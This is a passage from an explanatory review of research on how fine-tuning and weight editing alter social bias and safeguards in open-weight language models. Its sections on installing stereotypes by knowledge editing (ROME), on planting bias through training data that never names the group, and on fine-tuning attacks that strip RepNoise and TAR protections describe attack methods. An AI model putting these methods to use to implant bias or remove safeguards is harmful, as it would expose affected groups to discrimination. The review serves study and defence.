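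Neither the Chinese nor the German variant of Llama-3.1 clearly differed from the original over all the prompts. On the thousand most toxic prompts, however, the Chinese variant's rate was 10.2% and the German variant's was 5.7%, compared with 7.2% for the original. Both differences were larger than chance would explain.

None of the twelve variants came with safety test results, so a user could not have known any of this before downloading one. The sample is weaker evidence of how many people the problem affects, because a few variants may account for most of the use. The variants had about 64,000 downloads in the month before the study, but the Chinese one accounted for nearly two thirds of them, and two others had 64 and 16. Hawkins and colleagues did not know exactly what data or methods the variants' makers had used, so these results cannot explain why one variant changed more than another.

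### Four methods and nine kinds of bias

Fine-tuning might also change how much a model stereotypes. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) used BBQ to study this, and compared LoRA with three other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. IA³ multiplies some of the model's activations by trained numbers. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains a short series of tokens that the software places before every input. These tokens are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. P-tuning is a more elaborate version of prompt tuning.

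They applied all four methods to chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, using two popular conversation datasets that other researchers had already cleaned. They trained 264 variants and discarded 29, because 10 produced invalid outputs and 19 had become very bad at conversation. Discarding these was sensible, but 13 of them were versions of Llama made with prompt tuning, so the results may make that method look better than it is.

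Before fine-tuning, Qwen correctly declined to choose a person on 95% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, Mistral on 66%, Llama on 57% and Gemma on 28%. Across all the fine-tuned variants, accuracy on these questions fell significantly. It fell by at least 13 percentage points in a quarter of the training configurations, and by at least 30 in the worst quarter of Llama's. However, the average bias score on the same questions did not change significantly.

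These two results are compatible because of how BBQ computes the score. If every wrong answer names a person, the ambiguous bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of anti-stereotyped ones. The model in the earlier example declines to choose in 60 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 30 and goes against it in 10, so its score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. If, after fine-tuning, it declines in only 40, follows the stereotype in 40 and goes against it in 20, its score is still 0.20, although it gives a third more stereotyped answers.

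Taraghi and colleagues give detailed figures for one training configuration, averaged over the four models. The last column below applies the same arithmetic to the two columns before it, again assuming that every wrong answer names a person.

| Method | Accuracy when the text gives the answer | Accuracy on ambiguous questions | Ambiguous bias score | Stereotyped answers per 100 ambiguous questions |
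|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | +0.2 points | −5.9 points | +0.007 | +3.3 |
| IA³ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Prompt tuning, 20 tokens | −12.5 | −9.4 | −0.040 | +2.7 |
| Prompt tuning, 100 tokens | −24.3 | −32.8 | −0.061 | +13.4 |
| P-tuning, 20 tokens | −9.6 | −21.6 | −0.002 | +10.7 |

After prompt tuning with 100 tokens, the models gave about 13 more stereotyped answers per 100 ambiguous questions. Their bias score improved only because anti-stereotyped answers increased even more, so a developer who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that the models had become fairer. Gemma shows the same pattern over the whole study, with significantly lower accuracy and a significantly lower bias score on ambiguous questions.

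Taraghi and colleagues recommend LoRA and IA³ over the two methods that train tokens, and the table supports this recommendation. But IA³'s record may be less impressive than it looks, because changes of exactly zero suggest that this version hardly altered the models' answers to BBQ. When they applied the multiplication to a slightly different set of activations, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by 8.5 points on average, although with only four models the difference was not significant. IA³ is also rarely used. Of nearly 50,000 fine-tuned models whose settings they collected from Hugging Face, about 48,000 used LoRA and 100 used IA³. Over the whole study, LoRA significantly reduced accuracy on ambiguous questions.

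The choice of model mattered about as much as the method. Qwen showed no clear average change in any of the four fairness measures, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma all lost accuracy on both kinds of question. Training with DPO did less damage than training on example answers alone, and a lower learning rate (smaller steps during training) also helped. Neither the choice of conversation set nor the number of passes through it (one or five) made a consistent difference.

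Averages over the nine BBQ categories obscure changes within individual categories. Accuracy fell in nearly all of them, most for sexual orientation and nationality. For race and disability, models became both less accurate and more biased on questions where the text gives the answer. Models tended to worsen most in the categories where they had started out fairest. This may be partly because a model that already gets most questions in a category wrong has little room to do worse.

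Taraghi and colleagues also averaged the sizes of the bias scores, ignoring their direction. By that measure, a model that goes from 0.05 to −0.05 has not changed, although it now leans towards the opposite group. They counted 31 such reversals within categories, 18 of them for sexual orientation. Most involved scores close to zero or models trained with P-tuning, so the average does not obscure many large reversals.

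A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests would not have revealed these problems. In the configuration shown in the table, LoRA raised the share of safe responses to 330 harmful requests by 4.9 points but lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions by 5.9 points. The problems also arose when the training data was not about people. Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 variants on programming exercises, and this also made the models less accurate on ambiguous questions and more biased on unambiguous ones.

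### Good advice in the wrong context

Neither of these studies can identify which training examples caused the damage. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) instead designed harmless training data to induce one particular bias. They had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write 1,000 questions and answers about animal breeding, where choosing by sex is appropriate, and 1,000 similar questions about gender equality among people, where it is not. They then fine-tuned four chat models on the animal examples and asked them the questions about people.

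Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning conflict with human values, and answers that scored 70 or more counted as misaligned. Bakman and colleagues had already used the same model to check the training answers, and removed the few it flagged as objectionable.

| Model | Misaligned answers on gender equality, before | After training on animal breeding | After training on sharing research data |
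|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% |

The last column comes from a parallel experiment on privacy. Training on examples that rightly recommend keeping or sharing research data made the models more careless with people's private data, but had little effect on their answers about gender equality. The damage from the animal examples was similarly narrow. Scores on three general alignment tests hardly changed, and the models trained on animal breeding gave misaligned answers at most 3.3% of the time on any of them. A developer who relied on such tests would have approved a model that answers up to half of the gender equality questions badly.

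Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion and attribute it to similarities in how a model represents different questions. Asking which animals to keep for breeding is similar in structure to asking which applicants to hire, and the models' activations for the two kinds of question were already similar before fine-tuning. When a model multiplies a question's activations, h, by a weight matrix that fine-tuning has changed by ΔW, the result changes by hΔW. Questions with similar activations therefore receive similar changes, even if only one kind appeared in the fine-tuning data.

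As a simplified example, suppose the model represents the question about animals by the numbers (1, 0.2) and the one about applicants by (1, −0.2), and training has to add 2 to its tendency to choose by sex for animals. Adding twice the first number does this, but it also raises the tendency by 2 for applicants. Adding the first number plus five times the second would give 1 + 1 = 2 for animals and 1 − 1 = 0 for applicants. The animal examples do not favour this second solution, but examples about hiring would. In the privacy experiment, adding examples from the affected area to the training data prevented most of the damage.

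They tested the explanation in three ways. First, they steered the original model's activations by the average difference between misaligned and acceptable answers, which produced misaligned answers more often than a random change did. Second, they measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations for the training questions, then added that shift to the original model's activations for the questions about people. This also produced misaligned answers, without any fine-tuning. Third, they made the two kinds of question less similar inside the model during training, and misalignment fell substantially in most cases. This third test is the most direct evidence, but it also made the models learn the training data somewhat less well, which could account for some of the improvement.

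Similar wording explains only part of the effect. In the privacy experiment, rephrasing the test questions to share as few words as possible with the originals lowered the rate of misaligned answers, but it remained far above its initial level.

These rates are probably close to a worst case. Bakman and colleagues wrote each test question to match a training example and then had a model make the questions harder, whereas a company's data on cattle would match questions about hiring only by accident. They also looked for the effect in real data by picking out 391 examples from Dolly that compare several options and choose one, such as which vehicles to avoid if you do not want a flat tyre. Models trained on these gave more misaligned answers than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples when asked questions like which applicants to avoid if you do not want an unreliable employee. So harmless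 examples of picking an option may be one way an ordinary dataset weakens fairness. The increase in toxicity that Hawkins and colleagues found with Dolly could still have a different cause, since a model can be willing to choose between groups without being abusive.

### Whether a debiased model stays debiased

These results seem to contradict the claim in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that once a base model (one without chat training) is unbiased, "its subsequent fine-tuning models will also be essentially unbiased". If so, one developer could correct a base model and everyone who fine-tuned it would benefit, as Jin and colleagues had hoped.

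BiasUnlearn trains a model to make stereotyped sentences less probable and matching anti-stereotyped sentences more probable, while a penalty keeps its predictions on unrelated text close to the original model's. If a bias starts to reverse, BiasUnlearn swaps the two sets of sentences for that bias. The main measure is the StereoSet score, the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability, so 50% is ideal. BiasUnlearn lowered the score from 67.7% to 51.7% for the base version of Llama 3 8B and from 65.2% to 49.9% for that of Mistral 7B, with little loss of language quality.

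The correction is a set of LoRA matrices, so it is easy to move between models. Liu and colleagues trained it on the base models and then added it to the chat versions that Meta and Mistral had released.

| Chat model | StereoSet score | With the base model's correction | With a correction trained on the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 50.8% | 48.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.2% | 53.6% | 49.2% |

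This result is useful because one correction can serve several versions of a model. But Liu and colleagues did not test whether the correction survives fine-tuning, because they did not fine-tune any corrected base model. If W is the base model's weights, T is the change that the company's chat training made, and D is the correction, then they tested W + T + D, where the correction comes last. Their claim concerns someone who fine-tunes W + D. The result is W + D + T′, where T′ is the change that training makes from the new starting point. If T′ cancels part of D, the bias returns.

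Liu and colleagues found that bias in a base model can outlast fine-tuning. Mistral's score was 65.2% both before and after the company's chat training, and Llama's fell only from 67.7% to 66.0%. They infer that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change these biases, and therefore that a model without them will stay that way. This is doubtful, because the correction may be much easier to undo than the original bias. The bias comes from all of the model's pretraining data, while the correction comes from about 12,600 examples and a few hundred training steps.

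The studies do not strictly conflict. Hawkins and Taraghi and their colleagues fine-tuned chat models that had never had this correction, and they measured abusive text and answers to questions instead of the probabilities of sentences. Jin and colleagues' two-stage experiments come closest to testing the claim, and in them the correction partly survived when the later data resembled the earlier data. A direct test would take few resources. Someone could fine-tune a base model with and without BiasUnlearn on the same data, such as Dolly, and compare StereoSet and BBQ scores before and after that fine-tuning.

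The claim would be too broad even if the correction survived that test, because fine-tuning can give a model a bias it did not have before. Before Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on animal breeding, it gave misaligned answers to only 0.6% of the questions on gender equality, so a correction had almost no bias to remove. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers to 34.4% of them.

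## Deliberately installing a bias by fine-tuning or editing weights

The users in the previous section did not intend to change how their models treat social groups. Someone who wants a model to express a particular stereotype can train it on examples chosen for that purpose, much as attackers chose poisoned records for loan classifiers. Someone with access to the weights can also edit them directly.

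### Fine-tuning and knowledge editing

In fine-tuning, the user picks the examples, and the training process determines how the weights change. Knowledge editing, which researchers developed to correct outdated facts without retraining, starts from a single statement. The user specifies a subject, a relation and a new answer, and the software calculates a change to a few selected weights that makes the model give that answer.

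ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. The activations for a subject, k\*, go in, and information about the subject, Wk\*, comes out. To make the output v\* instead, the smallest possible change is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^{*} - Wk^{*})\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^{*}}$$

The edit also changes the output for any other input k, by the same list of numbers multiplied by (k\*·k)/(k\*·k\*). If k\* is (2, 1) for the edited subject and k is (1, 1) for another subject, this fraction is 3/5, so the other subject's output changes by 60% as much. ROME adjusts the formula to protect inputs that are common in ordinary text, but the outputs for closely related subjects can still change.

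### One biased sentence

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, used knowledge editing to install stereotypes. They took 127 stereotyped statements from BBQ's ambiguous questions and added them one at a time to five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared ROME with fine-tuning a single layer on the statement and putting the statement in the prompt. They asked each model a question that the text did not settle, such as which of two people was the poor performer in math. For the 27 statements about race, the table gives the share of answers that matched the installed stereotype.

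| Model | Before | ROME | One-layer fine-tuning | Statement in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 63.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 22.2% | 96.3% | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 29.6% | 81.5% | 40.7% | 100% |
| Alpaca 7B | 59.3% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.2% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |

The prompt worked at least as well as ROME on four of the five models. A person who only wants biased answers in their own conversation therefore gains little from editing the weights. Editing is more useful if they want to share the model, because the edit stays in it.

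The effect of some edits depended heavily on how the question was worded. After ROME edits about gender, Vicuna gave the installed answer to 96% of the standard questions but only 24% of the reworded ones. These measurements are rough because they cover only 25 statements about gender. For example, the unedited Mistral v0.1 scored 12% on the reworded questions in one comparison and 0% in the other two.

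Chen and colleagues also tested whether one biased sentence affects answers about other groups. For each of five kinds of bias, they installed five randomly chosen statements one at a time and averaged the results. In Llama 3 8B, a ROME edit about gender raised the bias scores for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation. One-layer fine-tuning also had broad effects, while putting the statement in the prompt had much less effect. They called the effect on the model's overall fairness catastrophic.

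That description goes further than the evidence. The bias score counts every answer that names a person or group, whether or not it fits a stereotype, so a model that always picked someone at random would score 100%. Each edit also replaced "unknown" with a group in a question much like those in the test, so the model may have learned to stop answering "unknown" without becoming more prejudiced. Installing anti-stereotyped answers in the same way would help distinguish these explanations. The effect also varied with the statement used. After one-layer fine-tuning on a gender statement, Llama's race score had a standard deviation of 21.8 points across the five statements.

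The edits were hard to notice in ordinary use. After a ROME edit that installed a bias, average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than half a point. Edits that corrected false facts had similarly small effects, so a user cannot distinguish the two kinds of edit from such tests. Testing for bias before and after the edit could still reveal the damage.

Editing a fact about one person can also change what a model says about other people, even when the edit contains no stereotype. Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, built a set of 3,516 edits to biographical facts such as a person's birthplace or citizenship, and tested five models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. After some edits to one person's citizenship, GPT-J became less confident about the correct citizenship of Black and East Asian people from African and Asian countries.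 This is a loss of factual knowledge, which differs from stereotyping, but it was weaker for citizens of North American countries. Editing gender or citizenship also led to more sexist and xenophobic text.

Later work has mostly broadened the question instead of repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment on larger models. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines whether false, biased or unsafe statements spread through a model's multi-step reasoning. In *Position*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that editing appeals to attackers because it requires few resources and is hard to notice, and because people can upload and download altered models without anyone verifying them.

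### Installing a bias to find and remove it

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) installed stereotypes in a model to find the parts that produce them. They added one new token to the vocabulary to stand for a fictitious country, then trained only the numbers representing that token, using 500 short texts that expressed a stereotype such as "always late". All other weights stayed fixed, so the bias appeared only when someone used the new token.

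They looked for the source of the bias in the model's attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. For each head h, they calculated

$$\Delta_h = z_h(\text{biased answer}) - z_h(\text{unbiased answer})$$

where z_h is the amount the head adds to the model's score for the first token of an answer. A large positive value means that the head favours the biased answer. One repair switches off about 30 of the heads with the highest values. The other leaves the heads on and steers the activations by the average difference between unbiased and biased texts.

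Islam and colleagues tested both repairs with 92 prompts for each of five stereotypes, replacing the fictitious country with real ones. Another language model graded the responses from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (highly stereotyped). When human readers judged one of two responses less stereotyped, the grades matched their judgment 88% of the time.

| Model | Original | Bias installed | Prompt asking for no stereotypes | Prompt and heads off | Prompt and steering |
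|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 1.96 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 2.00 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Both repairs worked, but much of the improvement in most models came from the prompt. Installing a bias first added little to the repair that switches off heads. When Islam and colleagues chose the heads without installing a bias, scores changed by at most 0.07 for every model except Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 0.71 without the installed bias and 0.38 with it (lower is better). Switching off heads also lowered that model's score on a general knowledge test from 61% to 56%. Steering did not lower any model's score on that test.

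They conclude that a small set of reusable heads forms a "bias circuit". The best evidence is an experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, in which they copied the activations of 30 heads from the version with the installed bias into the original. This raised the stereotype score from 1.34 to 1.82, about three quarters of the way to the biased version's 2.00. But in Llama 3.1 8B, without the prompt, removing 12 heads identified only through the installed bias lowered the score from 1.49 to 1.14, and removing 12 random heads also lowered it, to 1.22. In that model, at least, the stereotypes do not seem to depend mainly on those heads.

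Installing the bias requires control of the model's internals, and so does repairing it by switching off heads or adding steering. Someone who downloads a biased open-weight model can make either repair, but a customer who uses the same model through a hosted service can only try a prompt. In these tests, a prompt alone left scores between 0.62 and 0.87. Anyone who can make the repairs can also reverse them.

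BiasGym also had an easier task than someone looking for a hidden bias. Islam and colleagues knew which stereotypes they were looking for, and their main repair tests measured stereotypes the models already had about real countries. They also tried the repairs on 45 other stereotypes, where steering lowered the scores from 0.35–0.51 to 0.01–0.05, but an existing steering method that did not install a bias did about as well. If the recipient can get the original weights from a trustworthy source, going back to them is simpler than either repair.

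### Training data that never mention the group

Fine-tuning can also install a bias without any openly biased examples. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (August 2026), Cho, Kim and colleagues reported that training data that didn't explicitly mention a group could increase a model's measured bias about that group. They fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on text in some runs and computer code in others. Their score is the BBQ bias measure for ambiguous questions, calculated only for the targeted group and multiplied by 100.

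| Model | Average rise after training on text | Average rise after training on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 points | 15.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 19.5 points | 2.5 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 16.4 points | 5.5 points |

The average across all models, both types of data and four kinds of bias was 14.2 points. Individual results ranged from 0.5 points for a gender stereotype to 46.3 for one about Muslims. A rise may partly reflect fewer "unknown" answers, as with BBQ's own score.

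Cho and colleagues tested the model repeatedly during training, and each result is the highest rise they measured, which exaggerates the effect. If training had no effect and six independent test results varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would still average about 3.8 points. Picking the highest could therefore account for some of the smallest results with code, but hardly for a rise of 46.3 points.

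Whether the peak is the right figure also depends on who controls the training. An attacker who trains the model can keep its most biased version, but one who only supplies the data cannot choose when the developer stops training, so the increase may be smaller. The 14.2-point figure is also measured against the original chat model, so it includes any damage that harmless fine-tuning would have done. Subtracting the change in a model trained for equally long on comparable ordinary data would give a better estimate of the targeted effect.

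Even with these reservations, the larger increases show that a developer cannot rule out a bias by checking whether the training data mention a group. The developer also has to test the trained model.

### Changes to one bias that affect others

Weight edits can also reduce stereotypes. The method in *BiasEdit* (2025) trains small networks to calculate weight changes that make stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equally probable. A penalty discourages changes to the model's other predictions. In figures that Islam and colleagues reproduce, BiasEdit lowered Llama 3 8B's StereoSet score for gender from 75.3% to 44.7%, slightly past the ideal of 50%.

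Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one bias changes others. They applied BiasEdit, a debiasing prompt and two kinds of activation steering to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of the 160 experiments targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and they then measured all four. Their main score combines bias with coherence:

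$$\text{score} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100-S)}{50}$$

L is the percentage of items where the model prefers a relevant sentence to an irrelevant one, and S is the StereoSet score.

The score for the targeted category improved significantly in 33 of 160 experiments (20.6%). Scores for the other categories worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 measurements (31.5%). Not all of this damage was an increase in bias. For example, a model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a mitigation brings S to the ideal 50 but lowers L to 70, the score falls to 70 even though the bias is gone. Some side effects were beneficial, so the two percentages do not show that mitigation usually does more harm than good.

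Religion had both the best and the worst side effects, which Chand and colleagues attribute partly to how closely models associate it with other categories. But StereoSet had only 78 items on religion, so changing the preference on four of them moves S by 5 percentage points. BiasEdit was the most successful method at lowering the targeted stereotype score, which fell in 72.5% of its experiments, but its results also varied most.

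In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) also found side effects from preference training. They trained three models with DPO on BBQ's gender questions and tested them on every BBQ category. Overall accuracy rose in all of them, but separating the ambiguous questions from those where the text gives the answer shows that some results got worse.

| Model | Gender, ambiguous | Physical appearance, ambiguous | Physical appearance, answer in text |
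|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.6% → 99.4% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% → 89.4% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% → 100% | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

On questions about physical appearance, the models seem to have become more likely to name a person, which improves accuracy when the text contains the answer but reduces it otherwise. Llama also became less accurate on ambiguous questions about disability and sexual orientation. But all three models improved on ambiguous questions about race, so training on gender can make answers about another characteristic fairer. These figures measure only accuracy, not whether the new errors followed stereotypes. Because the models were trained and tested on the same benchmark, it is also hard to tell how much they learned about fairness and how much about BBQ's format.

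A weight change rarely affects only one group, partly because, as Bakman and colleagues explained, questions with similar activations receive similar changes. Some of the similarity between groups comes from associations in the training text, such as those between religion and ethnicity, and some may come from the kind of answer a question requires. The correct answer to all of BBQ's ambiguous questions is "unknown", so a change that makes this answer less likely in questions about women can also make it less likely in questions about Muslims or disabled people.

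### Whether the scores predict discrimination

The largest model altered in any of these experiments has 9 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has 45 times as many. Chand and colleagues found that attempts to reduce bias generally harmed coherence more in smaller models. Edits to a larger model might therefore have fewer side effects, but their comparison included no model above 7 billion parameters.

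It is also uncertain how a higher bias score would affect decisions about people. An ambiguous BBQ question gives the model almost no information except the group, whereas a job application normally includes qualifications and experience. An installed stereotype might matter little when that information is clear but still decide between two similar candidates. Bias scores may be a poor guide to such decisions, since the earlier study by Steed and colleagues found that reducing a model's associations between occupations and pronouns hardly changed its later errors in classifying biographies.

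A direct test would give a model applications that differ only in the applicant's name, before and after someone installs a bias. Tripathy and Buckmann used such applications when they steered mortgage decisions. Repeating the test with strong, average and weak applicants would show whether the installed bias changes who gets approved and whether good qualifications protect an applicant from it.

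## Protecting mitigations after release, and deciding what access to give

Anyone who can edit a model's weights to install a stereotype can also edit them to remove a bias mitigation. Some researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards survive such changes. A developer can also keep the weights private and limit what users may do with the model. The law can make whoever alters a model responsible for the result.

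### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with much more effort. Ordinary training to refuse harmful requests is not durable, because a few steps of fine-tuning can undo it.

They re-tested two methods that were supposed to do better, using the protected models that the inventors had released. Representation noising (RepNoise) trains a model until its activations for harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, which should leave later fine-tuning with nothing to build on. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) begins similarly, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. The re-tested version of TAR was meant to stop a model from regaining knowledge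 useful for biological weapons.

In the inventors' tests, a model protected by RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, and TAR seemed to resist attacks of up to 5,000 training steps. Qi and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with the inventors' software, but ran each attack five times with different random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The published results were within the range they found, but the defences did much worse in some runs. In two of the three RepNoise settings they repeated, the most harmful of the five models was about as harmful as an unprotected model after the same fine-tuning. The TAR model initially scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test of biosecurity knowledge, the score expected from guessing. In each of three attacks, the most successful run raised this above 60%,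 close to the model's score before the protection was added.

An average over many attacks can hide this weakness. If an attack works in one run out of five, its average result looks poor, but someone who runs it five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of succeeding at least once. TAR's inventors averaged over 28 attacks, and 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings.

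Some of the knowledge had remained in the models. The first version of TAR scored over 45% on the biosecurity test without any fine-tuning when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format. A second version fixed this, but it reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, so the information must still have been in the weights. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues that found something similar for other methods of making models forget.

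They do not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible, and they accept that both methods may increase the resources that some attacks require. They advise specifying which changes a safeguard should withstand. They compare this to household safe ratings, one of which means that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### How stereotypes differ from weapons knowledge

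These re-tests scored harmful answers and knowledge about weapons, but did not measure social bias separately. Neither score shows whether a model treats groups differently, so the results may only partly apply to bias.

A developer can reasonably try to remove detailed knowledge about weapons from a model altogether, because it is rare in ordinary text and most users never need it. Stereotypes, however, are so common that a model could relearn them from almost any large new dataset. A model also has to know a stereotype to recognise one, for example when it screens posts for abuse or explains to a student why a joke is offensive. The developer therefore wants a model that knows the stereotype without acting on it. Scrambling the model's activations for everything connected with race could increase stereotyping, since the aligned model studied by Sun and colleagues stereotyped more when it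 failed to notice that a task might be about race.

Bias mitigations can also fail more often than defences against dangerous information and still be useful. A single accurate answer about a pathogen could do great harm, so a defence that fails in one run out of five is of little use. Bias in lending does most of its harm through approval rates, so a mitigation that survived in four out of five retrained models would still protect most applicants, provided the people retraining them were not trying to remove it.

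Companies that fine-tune a chat model on harmless data and lose part of its bias mitigation have what Qi and colleagues call the average-case problem. Qi and colleagues studied the worst-case problem of a determined attacker. A method that fails against attackers might still help these companies, and this would be easy to test. Someone could apply the method to a model's bias mitigation, fine-tune the model on the Dolly dataset and check whether toxicity and stereotyped answers rise less than they do without the method.

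### What a verified repair guarantees

A developer can also repair a bias after someone discovers it. In *FORGE*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a method that changes a model's weights in response to particular bad outputs and checks each change before keeping it. They tested it on prompts about people of different genders that led models to write abusive text.

FORGE lets the model continue a prompt and finds the point at which a toxicity classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 1, first exceeds 0.1. It removes the latest tokens one at a time to see which is most responsible. At that position it tries the 30 tokens the model considers most probable and separates those that keep the text toxic from those that do not. It then calculates a weight change that makes the most probable harmless token, j, beat the main toxic candidates, t:

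$$(W_j - W_t) \cdot h \ge m$$

Here h is the list of activations at that position, W_j and W_t are the rows of the model's last weight matrix that turn h into scores for the two tokens, and m is the required margin, 0.1 in the experiments. Finally, FORGE regenerates the whole continuation and cancels the change if the continuation's toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

Because nothing comes between this multiplication and the scores, the software can verify exactly that the harmless token wins. The certificate holds only for the prompts that FORGE repaired, which in GPT-2 were 9 of the 42 training prompts. On 1,886 other prompts, the differences in toxicity between gender groups fell by 72%, but without a guarantee. Hsu and colleagues also tried a second way of calculating the weight change, which alters earlier layers and gives no certificate for individual tokens. Across both versions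 and five models with up to 3 billion parameters, the differences between groups fell by 70% to 99.5%, and average toxicity fell by at least 70%. The repairs also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by up to 20%.

Later fine-tuning can invalidate the certificate without changing the last matrix. Suppose W_j − W_t is (0.3, −0.1) and h is (1, 2). The product is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which just meets the margin. If fine-tuning an earlier layer changes h to (1, 3.2), the product becomes 0.3 − 0.32 = −0.02, and the toxic token again scores higher than token j. A different system prompt would also change h. Hsu and colleagues did not test the repaired models after further fine-tuning. Their guarantee is much narrower than FARE's, which covers every classifier that a recipient might train.

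The check on the whole continuation also allows toxicity to rise by 0.02 at each step. With up to 15 repairs for each prompt, toxicity could in principle rise by 0.30 without failing the check. The check is also subject to every mistake the toxicity classifier makes.

FORGE looks most useful to a company that has found a few bad outputs and needs to fix them quickly. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same few dozen prompts did badly. Retraining all the weights reduced bias but multiplied perplexity by between 5 and nearly 300, leaving the models barely able to write. LoRA increased one Llama model's bias by 7%. FORGE also records which prompts it repaired, so the company can run them again after its next round of fine-tuning.

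### Hosting, limits on fine-tuning and repeated audits

Keeping the weights private is more reliable than protecting them after release. A developer that hosts a model keeps control of the software around it and can repair a bias for every user at once. Hosting does not stop users from drawing out biased answers with prompts, such as the pasted conversations in CoBia.

Hosting also has drawbacks for the people who use the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that running a model locally keeps sensitive data private and the version constant. A constant version matters for fairness because if a bank tests a hosted model for bias and the developer then updates it, the results may no longer apply, whereas a local copy changes only when the bank changes it.

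Hardware requirements can also limit who is able to use published weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer. The expense may keep most people from altering the largest open-weight models themselves, but it doesn't protect the small models used in most of the experiments described here.

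A developer deciding how much fine-tuning to offer as a service can refuse certain kinds of data, limit how far training may change the model, or offer none at all. The animal-breeding experiment of Bakman and colleagues showed that screening the data is not enough, and Qi and colleagues warn that monitoring hosted models may be difficult. The developer therefore needs to test the altered model before anyone uses it.

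This applies even more to companies that fine-tune their own copies, because nobody else will run the test. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident and that standard evaluations often miss it. One reason is that they report averages. Suppose fine-tuning adds 18 stereotyped answers per 100 questions about religion and removes one per 100 in each of eight other categories. The average across all nine categories rises by (18 − 8)/9, or about 1.1 per 100, which looks harmless.

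An audit should give the model the same questions before and after each adaptation and report the results for each category separately. For BBQ, it should count stereotyped answers as well as calculate the bias score, since the score can improve while the number of stereotyped answers rises. A lender or employer should also test its actual decisions with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

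Measuring each category separately takes many questions. If models give stereotyped answers 10% of the time, a comparison based on 100 independent questions per model has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and one based on 1,000 has a margin of about 2.6. Asking both models the same questions usually reduces the margin somewhat. Checking nine categories also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. An auditor who finds a problem in one category should retest it with new questions before blaming the fine-tuning.

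### Seven levels of access

In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Brammer (2023) tried to determine which kind of access carries the greatest risk of bias. The report rates six kinds of risk at each of seven levels of access. The ratings for bias go up and down as access increases.

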